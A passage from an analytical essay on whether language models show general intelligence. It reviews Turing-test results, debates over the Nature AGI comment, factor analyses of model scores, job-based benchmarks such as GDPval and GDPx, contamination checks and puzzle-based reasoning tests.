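A large experiment supports the conversational tier. In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test, and their study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. (Benjamin Bergen is a cognitive scientist, and the *Nature* comment was co-written by a different Bergen, the linguist Leon Bergen.)

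*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time, then picked which one they thought was the person after five minutes. The participants were 126 undergraduates in one experiment and 158 people from an online research platform in the other. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the program about half the time. A later experiment used fifteen-minute conversations and 205 new participants.

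| Program | Instructions | Conversation | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | Baseline | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
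| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | Baseline | 15 minutes | 17% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it over the real person nearly three times out of four. The longer experiment suggests that hurried conversations weren't the only reason. However, the judges mostly made small talk and tended to take spelling mistakes, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a person, so a very knowledgeable program could do better by hiding what it knew. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. ELIZA works from a small set of rules, so its 23% also suggests that some judges were easy to fool.

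The persona told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Without it, the researchers told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The goal in both conditions was to seem human, and the persona supplied much of the method. GPT-4.5 carried out that method extremely well, but when it had to find its own, the rate at which judges took it for human fell from 73% to 36%. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. The result supports the claim that a model can serve the goal, but it is mild evidence against the claim that its steps are varied, at least for a model of early 2025.

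### Objections about parrots, world models and errors

Chen and colleagues answer a series of objections, several of which have little to do with generality. For example, they answer the objection about agency by saying that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent even if it only answered questions, and the one about slow learning by saying that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed one year. The objections about novelty, world models and errors bear more directly on whether good performance on one kind of task is evidence of good performance on others.

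Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" think that the models only recombine patterns from their training text. As Johnson reports the objection, the models must therefore fail on truly new problems. That may not follow, since composers recombine the same twelve notes to write new music, and a plan for an awkward house move recombines familiar steps such as subletting and storage. The important question is how freely a system can recombine what it has learned. The objection does lead to a useful prediction, which is that a system that could only repeat familiar combinations would do much worse when a problem required an unfamiliar one.

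The *Nature* comment sets a low bar for having a world model. A system only has to be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, according to a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous. This is close to what someone needs to change plans. A person who can predict what will happen if the landlord withdraws the day before the move has a reason to line up a sublet. But answering that question when someone asks it is easier than thinking to ask it halfway through planning, so correct answers would show only that the model has part of what it needs to change plans.

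In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answered the objection that these models understand only words. They noted that popular models already took images as well as text, and that some systems handled sound and video. These inputs widen the range of goals a person can set. For example, a tenant can send a photograph of a damp wall instead of describing it.

One objection is that language models sometimes state false things with great confidence, which is called hallucination. The *Nature* comment replies that this is becoming less common, and that people have false memories and biases too. Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the models' mistakes can be completely unlike human ones. Another reader adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that her errors would probably cluster there, while a model's errors are unpredictable. David Duffy, who is more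 sympathetic to the comment, compares models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He thinks such people can still be generally intelligent.

Duffy seems right that an odd gap in ability doesn't disqualify a system. But his comparison shows why exams mislead. Someone with severe memory loss might pass a law exam using what she learned years ago but be unable to run a case for a week, because she would forget what the client had told her. An examiner who knew about her condition wouldn't conclude from her passing that she could do the job.

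Reactions to the comment as a whole have been mixed. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) brought it to the attention of philosophers, many of whom read the blog. Martin Peterson called it convincing on Daily Nous, while Will Conner was shocked by how briefly it dealt with objections. In a reply published in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), the Italian researcher Alfredo Vannacci argues that what we know of how language models work already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. That objection depends on how much we know about the mechanism. Johnson quotes Leon Bergen, who takes the other side, as saying that "we do not understand why we were successful".

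### From passing an exam to wider competence

All three arguments depend on inferring what a model can do in general from what it has done. We constantly make this inference about people, as when a hospital hires a doctor who has passed exams that covered only a small sample of the cases she will see. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that the inference is unsafe for language models. They note that developers often tune a model to the exact kinds of question in an exam, and that models that pass legal and medical exams aren't fully qualified lawyers or doctors.

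Passing an exam is weaker evidence of wide competence in a model than in a person, because the model may have passed by training on similar questions. A person could in theory memorise enough similar questions to pass, but few have the time or the memory. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that any candidate with wide competence has a 0.9 chance of passing, while a person without it has a 0.1 chance and a model without it has a 0.8 chance. If we initially thought wide competence was as likely as not, a pass should make us 90% confident that the person has it (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1)), but only about 53% confident that the model does (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)).

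Tim Maudlin offers an analogy for this in his comments on Daily Nous. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store is fruit, but not once you learn that many people have been working hard to make things that only look like fruit. Wanting better evidence in the second case isn't biased.

The inference is sound for people because their abilities tend to go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. Psychologists have repeatedly found the same pattern with different tests and populations. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people's scores across a set of tests, so an exam result helps predict abilities the exam didn't test.

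Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models. He took 19 models with scores on five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, a single factor's share for n tests is

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

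so five unrelated tests would give 20%, and five perfectly correlated ones would give 100%.

Some of the 90% arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, which would make even unrelated abilities rise together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the average correlation was 0.71 and the factor's share was 77%, which agrees with the formula. He also cites a larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac, who found a share of about 66% across 591 models. They called what the models had achievement rather than intelligence, and found little evidence of *fluid* intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

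These correlations, which make models look even more unified than people, may result from how companies build the models. A company with more money and more data can improve its model on all five tests at once, and has a reason to, because it will publish the scores. Krakauer points out that models also share much of their training text. He finds signs that their abilities have started to separate. On four of the tests, the factor's share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. Some of the fall may come from newer models bunching near the top of the easier tests, where small differences are mostly noise.

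He then subtracts the general factor and finds an average correlation of −0.24 between what remains of the scores, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities. That average is weak evidence on its own, because when five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, subtracting it forces the average correlation to about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. After the subtraction, competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science (+0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (+0.53). If this pattern holds up in larger samples, a model's arithmetic score would be a poor guide to its science score once its overall level is known.

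A bigger difficulty is that correlation measures only relative performance. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 out of 100 on a bar exam, and 2, 3 and 4 out of 100 at running a client's case. The correlation is perfect, but even the best model is bad at running a case. We can infer competence from a human's pass because we have watched generations of people who passed go on to practise. We have no such history for models. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, compared ChatGPT in 2023 to a space alien that could suddenly communicate with us. If such an alien passed the bar exam, we would want to see it handle a few cases before judging it competent, and the same applies to a model.

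To justify inferring how well a model does some kind of work from its exam score, researchers would have to test many models on both the exam and a wide sample of the work, and show that a given score goes with a given level at the work. The developers must not have trained for the exam in a way that raises the score without improving the work. Researchers would also need to recheck the relationship when training methods change. In Krakauer's five-test analysis, adding one model, DeepSeek V3, turned the direction of the general factor by 6.4 degrees, while no addition to the four-test version turned it by more than 0.57 degrees. A link between exams and work lasts longer for people because they don't acquire a new way of learning every few months.

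An easier approach is to add a task that exam training doesn't prepare a model for, such as interviewing a confused client. If widely competent candidates manage this with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2, success would raise our confidence in the earlier model from 53% to about 82%. Tests with unfamiliar obstacles are valuable for the same reason, and they give more direct evidence about whether a model's problem-solving steps are general.

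Sceptics can also conclude too much from the weakness of exams. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which argues that AGI is impossible, appeals to recent audits of the methods behind benchmark scores. If those audits are right, high scores are poorer evidence of general ability than they seem. That weakens one reason to think current models are general, but it doesn't show that they aren't, or that AGI is impossible. The impossibility claim has to rest on the work's other argument, that mathematics can't adequately model the kinds of system an engineer would need to model to produce AGI.

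### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often complain that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think some of the sceptics' reluctance comes from a wish to keep something special for human beings, and some from loyalty to rival theories of AI. They reject the objection that a system must work in a certain way. Other critics predict that a system won't succeed if it works as it does, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that passing a well-constructed test refutes this prediction.

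The usual reply is that the old tests were poor measures of what people cared about. In a 2003 student project, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines, with a word list, that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as continuing a number series, guessed at the rest, and could do nothing else. Nobody concluded that it was more intelligent than the average person, and rejecting the test was reasonable because the program had shown that such narrow abilities were enough for an above-average score.

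This suggests that dropping a test is fair only if the critic can name something the test was supposed to indicate and show that a system can pass without it. The Turing result partly meets this condition, because judges rewarded typos and ignorance. The argument that the test can't have required intelligence because a machine has passed doesn't meet it. The new standard should also apply to people. According to Johnson, the *Nature* article objects that industry leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which we don't require of any individual before we call her intelligent. That objection is right, though an employer may still need reliability for other reasons.

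The standard for AGI can also be lowered. Nilsson's standard in 2005 was that machines could automate most paid tasks, and few people would say that language models have met it. Someone who now calls them AGI because they aren't narrow is using an easier standard than his. *Turing cycles* reports that the *Nature* comment begins from Turing's 1950 paper and argues that Turing would be satisfied with current AI. But Turing is an uncertain authority for the old goal, because he may never have meant his game as a test of *general* intelligence. Kenny Easwaran points out on Daily Nous that Turing's paper asks whether machines can think, and that the word "intelligence" occurs only once after the title.

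The dispute now affects a very large contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the agreement as revised in October 2025. Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts must verify the claim. If the panel chooses its tests after seeing the model, the losing side will be able to say that the standard was changed. The panel would do better to publish the tasks and the required level of performance in advance, and to keep the exact questions secret.

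## Measuring how wide a range of tasks a model can do

To measure how varied a model's goals are, a tester would ideally list the kinds of goal people have, draw tasks at random from each kind, measure how well people and the model do them, and check that the model hadn't already seen the answers. Existing tests take shortcuts at every step, mostly for good practical reasons, and these shortcuts limit what a score can show.

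### Listing the kinds of goal

Nobody has a complete list of human goals, so test designers borrow lists that people made for other purposes. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and as skilled at cognitive tasks as an adult with a good education. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that summarises about a century of human mental tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

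One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory ones and derive their ten from the rest. The excluded abilities include smell, touch and the sense of one's own movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half of the total score. A model without a body could score at most 50% on that measure, however well it reasoned.

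OpenAI's test GDPval takes its tasks from jobs. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. This left 44 of 831 occupations. The tasks require real work products, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). GDPval excludes manual work, communication between people, and anything that needs private data, specialist software or a lot of unwritten know-how.

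Both lists also leave out most of what people want outside work. Someone may want to make peace with her brother, keep a toddler happy on a long train journey, or plan a funeral that both sides of the family can bear. These goals are hard to score, which is probably why test designers avoid them. OpenAI does have a test of challenging everyday tasks, LifeVal. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the company's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, beat the older GPT-6 Astra on it at about a seventh of the cost. This result ranks the two models but doesn't measure how many everyday tasks either can do.

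### Drawing a sample

Suppose a model attempts 100 randomly drawn tasks and fails none. If it fails a fraction p of all such tasks, the chance of this perfect score is (1 − p)^100. For p = 0.03 that is about 0.048, so a model with a 3% failure rate would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. By the usual convention, testers can't rule out a failure rate unless it would make the result rarer than that. For n tasks, the highest rate they can't rule out is

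p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation. If these were random samples, perfect scores would mean the following.

| Tasks, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 (one occupation, published set) | 45% |
| 30 (one occupation, full set) | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
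| 220 (whole published set) | 1.4% |
| 1,320 (whole full set) | 0.2% |

A low overall failure rate can hide a serious gap. If a model fails 3% of tasks, those failures might be scattered, or they might cover one entire kind of goal, such as every task that depends on what a colleague said last week. Evidence of breadth therefore requires enough tasks of each kind. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 3% for each of 44 occupations would take 4,400 random tasks without a failure, 100 for each occupation.

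*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks, called GDPWorks, which bring the number of occupations covered to 80. They broaden the range of goals more than they improve the sampling within each occupation, because the new occupations have only two or three tasks each. If a model succeeds at both tasks in an occupation, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of 78% there.

All these limits assume random sampling, and GDPval's tasks aren't a random sample of anyone's work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them, based on their own jobs, and reviewers checked each task about five times. The tasks are realistic, but each had to fit into a prompt with its files attached. Suppose half of all real assignments come with incomplete briefs, and a model fails all of them. The model could pass 100 tasks with complete briefs and still fail half of the real assignments,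 and testing it on another thousand such tasks wouldn't reveal the problem.

Task selection can also make models look worse. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes a widely used average of ten tests. The index's makers replaced some tests that models had nearly mastered with harder business tests, which keeps the index useful for ranking new models. But if testers keep removing tasks that models can do, the index will increasingly consist of tasks that models do badly, and a low score will be weak evidence of how they perform across the whole range.

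### Setting a human baseline

GDPval uses an experienced professional's work as the baseline. Other experts in the same occupation compare it with the model's work, with both unlabeled, and say which is better or whether they are equally good. A comparison takes over an hour on average, and two experts agree only 71% of the time. Unlabeled work can also still reveal its source. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

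GDPval's main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. If a model were as good as the experts and they tied 20% of the time, each would win 40%, so the model would score 60%. A model that scored 50% would then be slightly worse than the experts. However, a model can lose every comparison and still do acceptable work, so this score doesn't measure the minimum competence that the criterion for variety of goals requires.

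GDPval compares models with experts in 44 professions, so a model that came close to the experts in most of them would have a wider range of occupational skills than any one person.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare models with one imaginary person. They say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything the test covers, which is more than a college degree requires. An ordinary graduate would presumably score lower. Anyone using the test to judge whether a model can do as wide a range of tasks as a person should give it to some graduates to find out how much lower.

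### Scores on ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues count each of the ten abilities as 10% of the total score. They specify tasks and examples instead of one fixed set of questions, so that people can grade a model with the best tests available at the time.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
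| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
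| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These results are dated. In August 2026, the project's website still gave 57% as the latest score and included no newer models. But the results still show how uneven GPT-5's abilities were, with full marks in reading, writing and mathematics but none for storing new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) and Reynolds's *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) both point out that a simple average partly hides such gaps.

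Developers often work around the memory gap. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI introduced a feature in its programming tool Codex that lets the model keep notes during long sessions and search earlier parts of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues call some workarounds of this sort "capability contortions" and say they give a brittle illusion of generality. This seems too strict for judging the variety of goals a model can achieve. A forgetful person who always carries a notebook can keep appointments, and we don't usually discount that because of the notebook. If the notes fail on long or complicated jobs, the model can't achieve those goals, and testing it on such jobs will show this.

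The test is less informative about how varied a model's problem-solving steps are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that breadth here means covering different domains and doesn't require transferring skills to new conditions. The most relevant items are in on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 got full marks for planning, which includes tasks such as fitting three European cities with limited flights into 14 days. It got none for adaptation, which tests whether someone sorting cards can work out an unstated rule from being told only whether each choice is right. Working out the rule this way is close to what a person does when a usual method stops working, but adaptation makes up only 1% of the total score.

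### Scores on real jobs

When OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Some failures were superficial, such as the stray black squares in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, which disappeared when a prompt told it to check its work. Better prompting raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, so part of the original gap came from the instructions rather than the model's abilities.

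The newer results are harder to interpret. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and said it had scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval. IBTimes UK reports the gain but no absolute score, so we can't tell how well the model did on the test.

The same generation of models looks much weaker on GDPx, an independent test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026. The test covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, software, finance and law, and limits each task to eight hours. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

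One likely reason for the difference is that GDPval's prompts contain all the information a model needs, whereas in GDPx's finance tasks the model has to find it. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a mock deal in which a fund buys most of a snack company, with the relevant facts scattered through about 2,000 files. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did worse on GDPval when the prompt gave less context. So a model may write a good investment memo when given the right figures, but not when it must work out which figures it needs. The goal is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has to find more of the steps itself.

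SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects advanced AI to make the most money, and left out others, such as government and insurance. Safety filters also reduced some scores, and GPT-6 Astra would have come first without the three fields where they were active. The 12% score therefore doesn't mean that models can do only 12% of professional work. It would be more informative beside the score of an experienced professional given the same files and eight hours.

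Strict marking can also make scores look low. In June 2026, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from long projects with thousands of emails, messages and other files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. But if a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each with probability 0.85, it will meet all 20 only about 4% of the time (0.85^20). A client might be happy with much of that work or find all of it useless, depending on which requirements the model missed. Strict marking can't explain, though, why no model met even half the requirements on 31 of the AA-Briefcase tasks.

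### Checking for contamination

The most direct way to check for contamination is to search the training data, as the K2-Horizon developers did. Outsiders usually can't do this, because most companies don't publish their training data.

To test whether a model has memorised answers, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions or asking similar ones. If a model gets 90% of the original questions right but only 70% of equally difficult new versions, the difference suggests that it had memorised some answers. Testers can check that the two sets are equally difficult by giving both to people who have seen neither.

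Another method is to write questions about events after the model's training. OpenAI did something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to exploit software flaws. It acknowledged that exposure to old flaws might affect the results, so it also tested the model on two new sets, one covering the summer of 2026. But new material soon becomes old. OpenAI has published the prompts and files for GDPval's 220 open tasks, so developers of later models could have trained on them.

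Testers can also keep their questions secret. Pearl, a company that sells professional services combining AI with human experts, tested 25 models on about 510 unpublished questions in business, health, law, pets and technology. Pearl reported in *Top AI Models Still Fall Short of Expert Judgment* (2026) that the leaders on public tests didn't consistently lead on its own. This might be due to contamination, but there are more ordinary explanations. Pearl's questions cover different subjects, and its top four models scored between 71.9% and 72.7%. With 510 questions, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the order of those four is almost meaningless. Pearl also benefits commercially if people think AI needs expert supervision.

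Companies can train models on tasks very similar to those in a test, even if the test is kept secret. According to Tamindir, the 14 start-ups that wrote GDPx's tasks also sell training data to AI companies. A model may therefore have been trained on tasks written by the same start-ups.

Whether such practice matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A model that can complete new tax returns after training on thousands of them can serve that goal, just as an accountant can after years of practice. A model that had only memorised the answers for particular taxpayers couldn't help anyone else. Neither kind of success is good evidence that a model could handle a job its developers had never thought of.

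Testers can leave out questions they know a model has seen. If 40 of the 100 tasks in the earlier example had leaked, 60 successes would remain, and the failure rate could be as high as 4.9% instead of 3%. But testers usually don't know which questions the model has seen, and no formula can correct for that.

### Finding a common factor across models

If models that do well on one test do well on others, a few tests might be enough to predict the rest. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method for studying this. It starts with a table of models and their test scores, calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and looks for a small number of unobserved variables that would account for the correlations. With one such variable, the equation is

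z = λ × G + e

where z is how far a model's score on a test is above or below the average model's, G is the model's position on the common factor, λ (lambda) is the test's *loading*, or how closely it follows the factor, and e is whatever is specific to that model on that test. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of about 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in that test's scores that the factor accounts for.

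Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, labelled comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX were the best models at language modelling but mediocre at the other two. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac reported a strong general factor, with an average loading of 0.81 over 12 tests. But a single factor didn't fit the data well, and they needed another, weaker one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

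Later studies mostly support a strong general factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component accounted for 75% of the variation across eight Danish-language tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found the same figure for 156 models on ten popular tests, and every test had a loading above 0.76. The paper presents this as evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many of the tests measure the same thing. Ten tests that rank models in nearly the same order may provide little more information about breadth than two or three.

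A common factor across models doesn't show that any one of them has a general ability. Suppose ten companies each sell a package of five programs that share no code, one for translation, one for arithmetic and so on. Richer companies make all five of their programs better. Scores on the five tasks could then be perfectly correlated across packages, and a single factor would account for all the variation. But that factor would reflect the companies' budgets, and each program would still do only one task.

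Krakauer makes a related distinction between *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern in people's test scores, and *psychological g*, a single mental capacity that would explain it. Psychologists have argued about the second since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could arise if different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and claims that a general factor in language models has nothing in common with the human one. It attributes the factor to training data, architecture, sensitivity to prompts and how models split text. These are plausible causes, but the paper presents the list as a theorem without showing that they are the only ones.

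Factor analysis can also hide a field in which all models fail. Every model scored zero on GDPx's law tasks, so the scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything. Law would drop out of the analysis, and the remaining fields could still show a strong general factor. Conversely, ten identical copies of a perfectly general system would show no common factor, because their scores wouldn't differ.

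The same caution applies to sceptical results. Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, compared six older models on 1,000 law questions and 240 reasoning items, and concluded that skills transfer only to a limited extent. With six models, a correlation must be above about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a real relationship. They also compared different models, whereas transfer happens within a single model. To measure transfer, researchers could train one model on law and test whether its reasoning about other subjects improves.

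### Measuring generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think testers should stop trying to measure intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests of intelligence are poor predictors of how useful a model is. For example, scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI don't closely match users' preferences between models.
2. People who rely on such tests make up to three assumptions: that a model should do many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent them (stability), and that intelligence is a real property behind the results (realism).
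3. Generality doesn't depend on the other two assumptions, and it is the only one that evaluation needs.
4. Therefore testers should measure how widely and reliably a model performs, and leave intelligence out of it.

They define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from some distribution Q. This resembles Goertzel's formula and has the same difficulty, since someone must choose Q.

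A thought experiment is meant to support the third step. Three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first assumes only generality and trains a robot on all three sports, and it does well. The second assumes stability and trains a robot on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. This comparison is unfair because the first engineer knew about polo and the second didn't. If both had left it out, the first robot might have failed too. The third engineer looks for a general athletic ability and fails, supposedly because no such ability could fit all three sports. But the first robot succeeds by learning something that transfers between them, which seems a lot like the ability the third engineer was looking for.

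Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only the hardest tasks and another only trivial ones. They therefore plot the success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h, calculate how widely success is spread along that scale, and call the reciprocal of the spread a direct measure of generality:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and Γ = 1/S

where h̄ is the average difficulty at which the model succeeds. This measure gives strange results. Suppose one model does every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another does every task up to difficulty 10. For a model that always succeeds up to difficulty H, S² is H³/12, so Γ is about 1.22 for the first model and 0.11 for the second. The second can do everything the first can and much more, yet it comes out as about eleven times less general. A measure of how sharply success falls off,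 reported together with how far it extends, would avoid this.

Neither version would reveal gaps between subjects. If legal and accounting tasks are equally common at each level of difficulty, a model that does every legal task and no accounting task has the same 50% success rate at each level as a model that does half of each. Judging breadth therefore requires scores for each kind of goal as well as for each level of difficulty.

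Dhar and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for testing many tasks. In their derivation, the error in estimating general performance has two sources, the limited number of questions on each task and the limited number of tasks. With n tasks, the second error shrinks only as 1/√n. The derivation therefore doesn't support their claim that, with m questions on each task, the overall error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). With 10 tasks and 1,000 questions on each, 1/√(nm) is 0.01 but 1/√n is about 0.32. Asking more questions about ten occupations improves the estimates for those ten but gives very little information about an eleventh. Even the corrected formula requires randomly sampled tasks, which the batteries described here don't use.

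The conclusion is still partly right, because a tester can report how many kinds of goal a model achieves, and how reliably, without deciding what intelligence is. An employer who needs a model for 40 known tasks may not need to know more than that. But Dhar and colleagues also want their measure to cope with tasks that change, and then it matters whether a model works more like Beth with her map or Alice with her memorised routes. They argue that overlap between tasks can explain the correlations between scores without a single capacity called intelligence. That may be true, but then a judge needs to know which methods overlap and how far they extend.

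## Testing chains of reasoning on structured puzzles

A model could do well on a broad set of tasks by recalling finished solutions, like Alice with her memorised routes, and still be unable to build a new sequence of steps. Tests of breadth rarely reveal this because most of them score only the final output.

Puzzles require *structured reasoning*, which means reaching an answer through a sequence of steps, each of which must be right for the next to work. These steps are easier to examine in puzzles because the rules fit in a paragraph, a program can check every move, and a tester can change one feature while leaving the rest alone. Researchers have mostly changed the names and numbers, the vocabulary or the length.

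### New names and numbers in a known problem

Suppose Sophia can peel 6 shrimps a minute and sauté 30 in 10 minutes, and she has 90 to prepare. Peeling takes 15 minutes and sautéing three batches takes 30, so she needs 45 minutes. Now suppose Claire can peel 8 clams a minute and sauté 40 in 15 minutes, and she has 200 to prepare. Anyone who understood the first problem can work out that Claire needs 100 minutes, but a model that had only memorised the first problem because it was in the training data (contamination) could not.

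Both problems fit a template that Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues present in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) and that Mondorf, Bell and colleagues reproduce in *LPDS* (2026). Mirzadeh's team took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and generated 50 new versions of each. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy generally fell on the new versions, and suggested that language models are limited in logical reasoning.

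The drop may be smaller than it looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models with a statistical method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the significance in half of those 8 cases. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, but a model that gets 190 × 14 wrong may still have set up the right calculation.

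A model may be affected even if its result isn't statistically significant. With 100 original questions, the score of a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of up to four percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of three or four points. Drops across many models also add less evidence than one might expect, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easy, every model would do worse on the new versions.

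Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompt formats, two asking for worked solutions in ordinary language and two for a short program. Five of the eight affected models no longer showed a significant drop under any of them. If those five had lacked the method altogether, rewording the examples in the prompt probably wouldn't have helped so much.

Mondorf and colleagues think random versions make models look too robust, so they search for difficult ones instead. They measure how much a model's response to one version differs from its correct responses to other versions of the same problem. A search program then changes one name or number at a time and keeps the versions where the response differs most. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much on these versions as on random ones. On moderately difficult versions, the models typically made small arithmetic mistakes, but on the hardest, their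 reasoning often went badly wrong.

That is evidence of fragile methods, though a search of this kind would find weak points in a person too. A teacher who tried thousands of versions of a question on a good pupil, and kept only those that confused her, would underestimate her. Both re-examinations also used fairly old open models, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

### A planning problem in unfamiliar words

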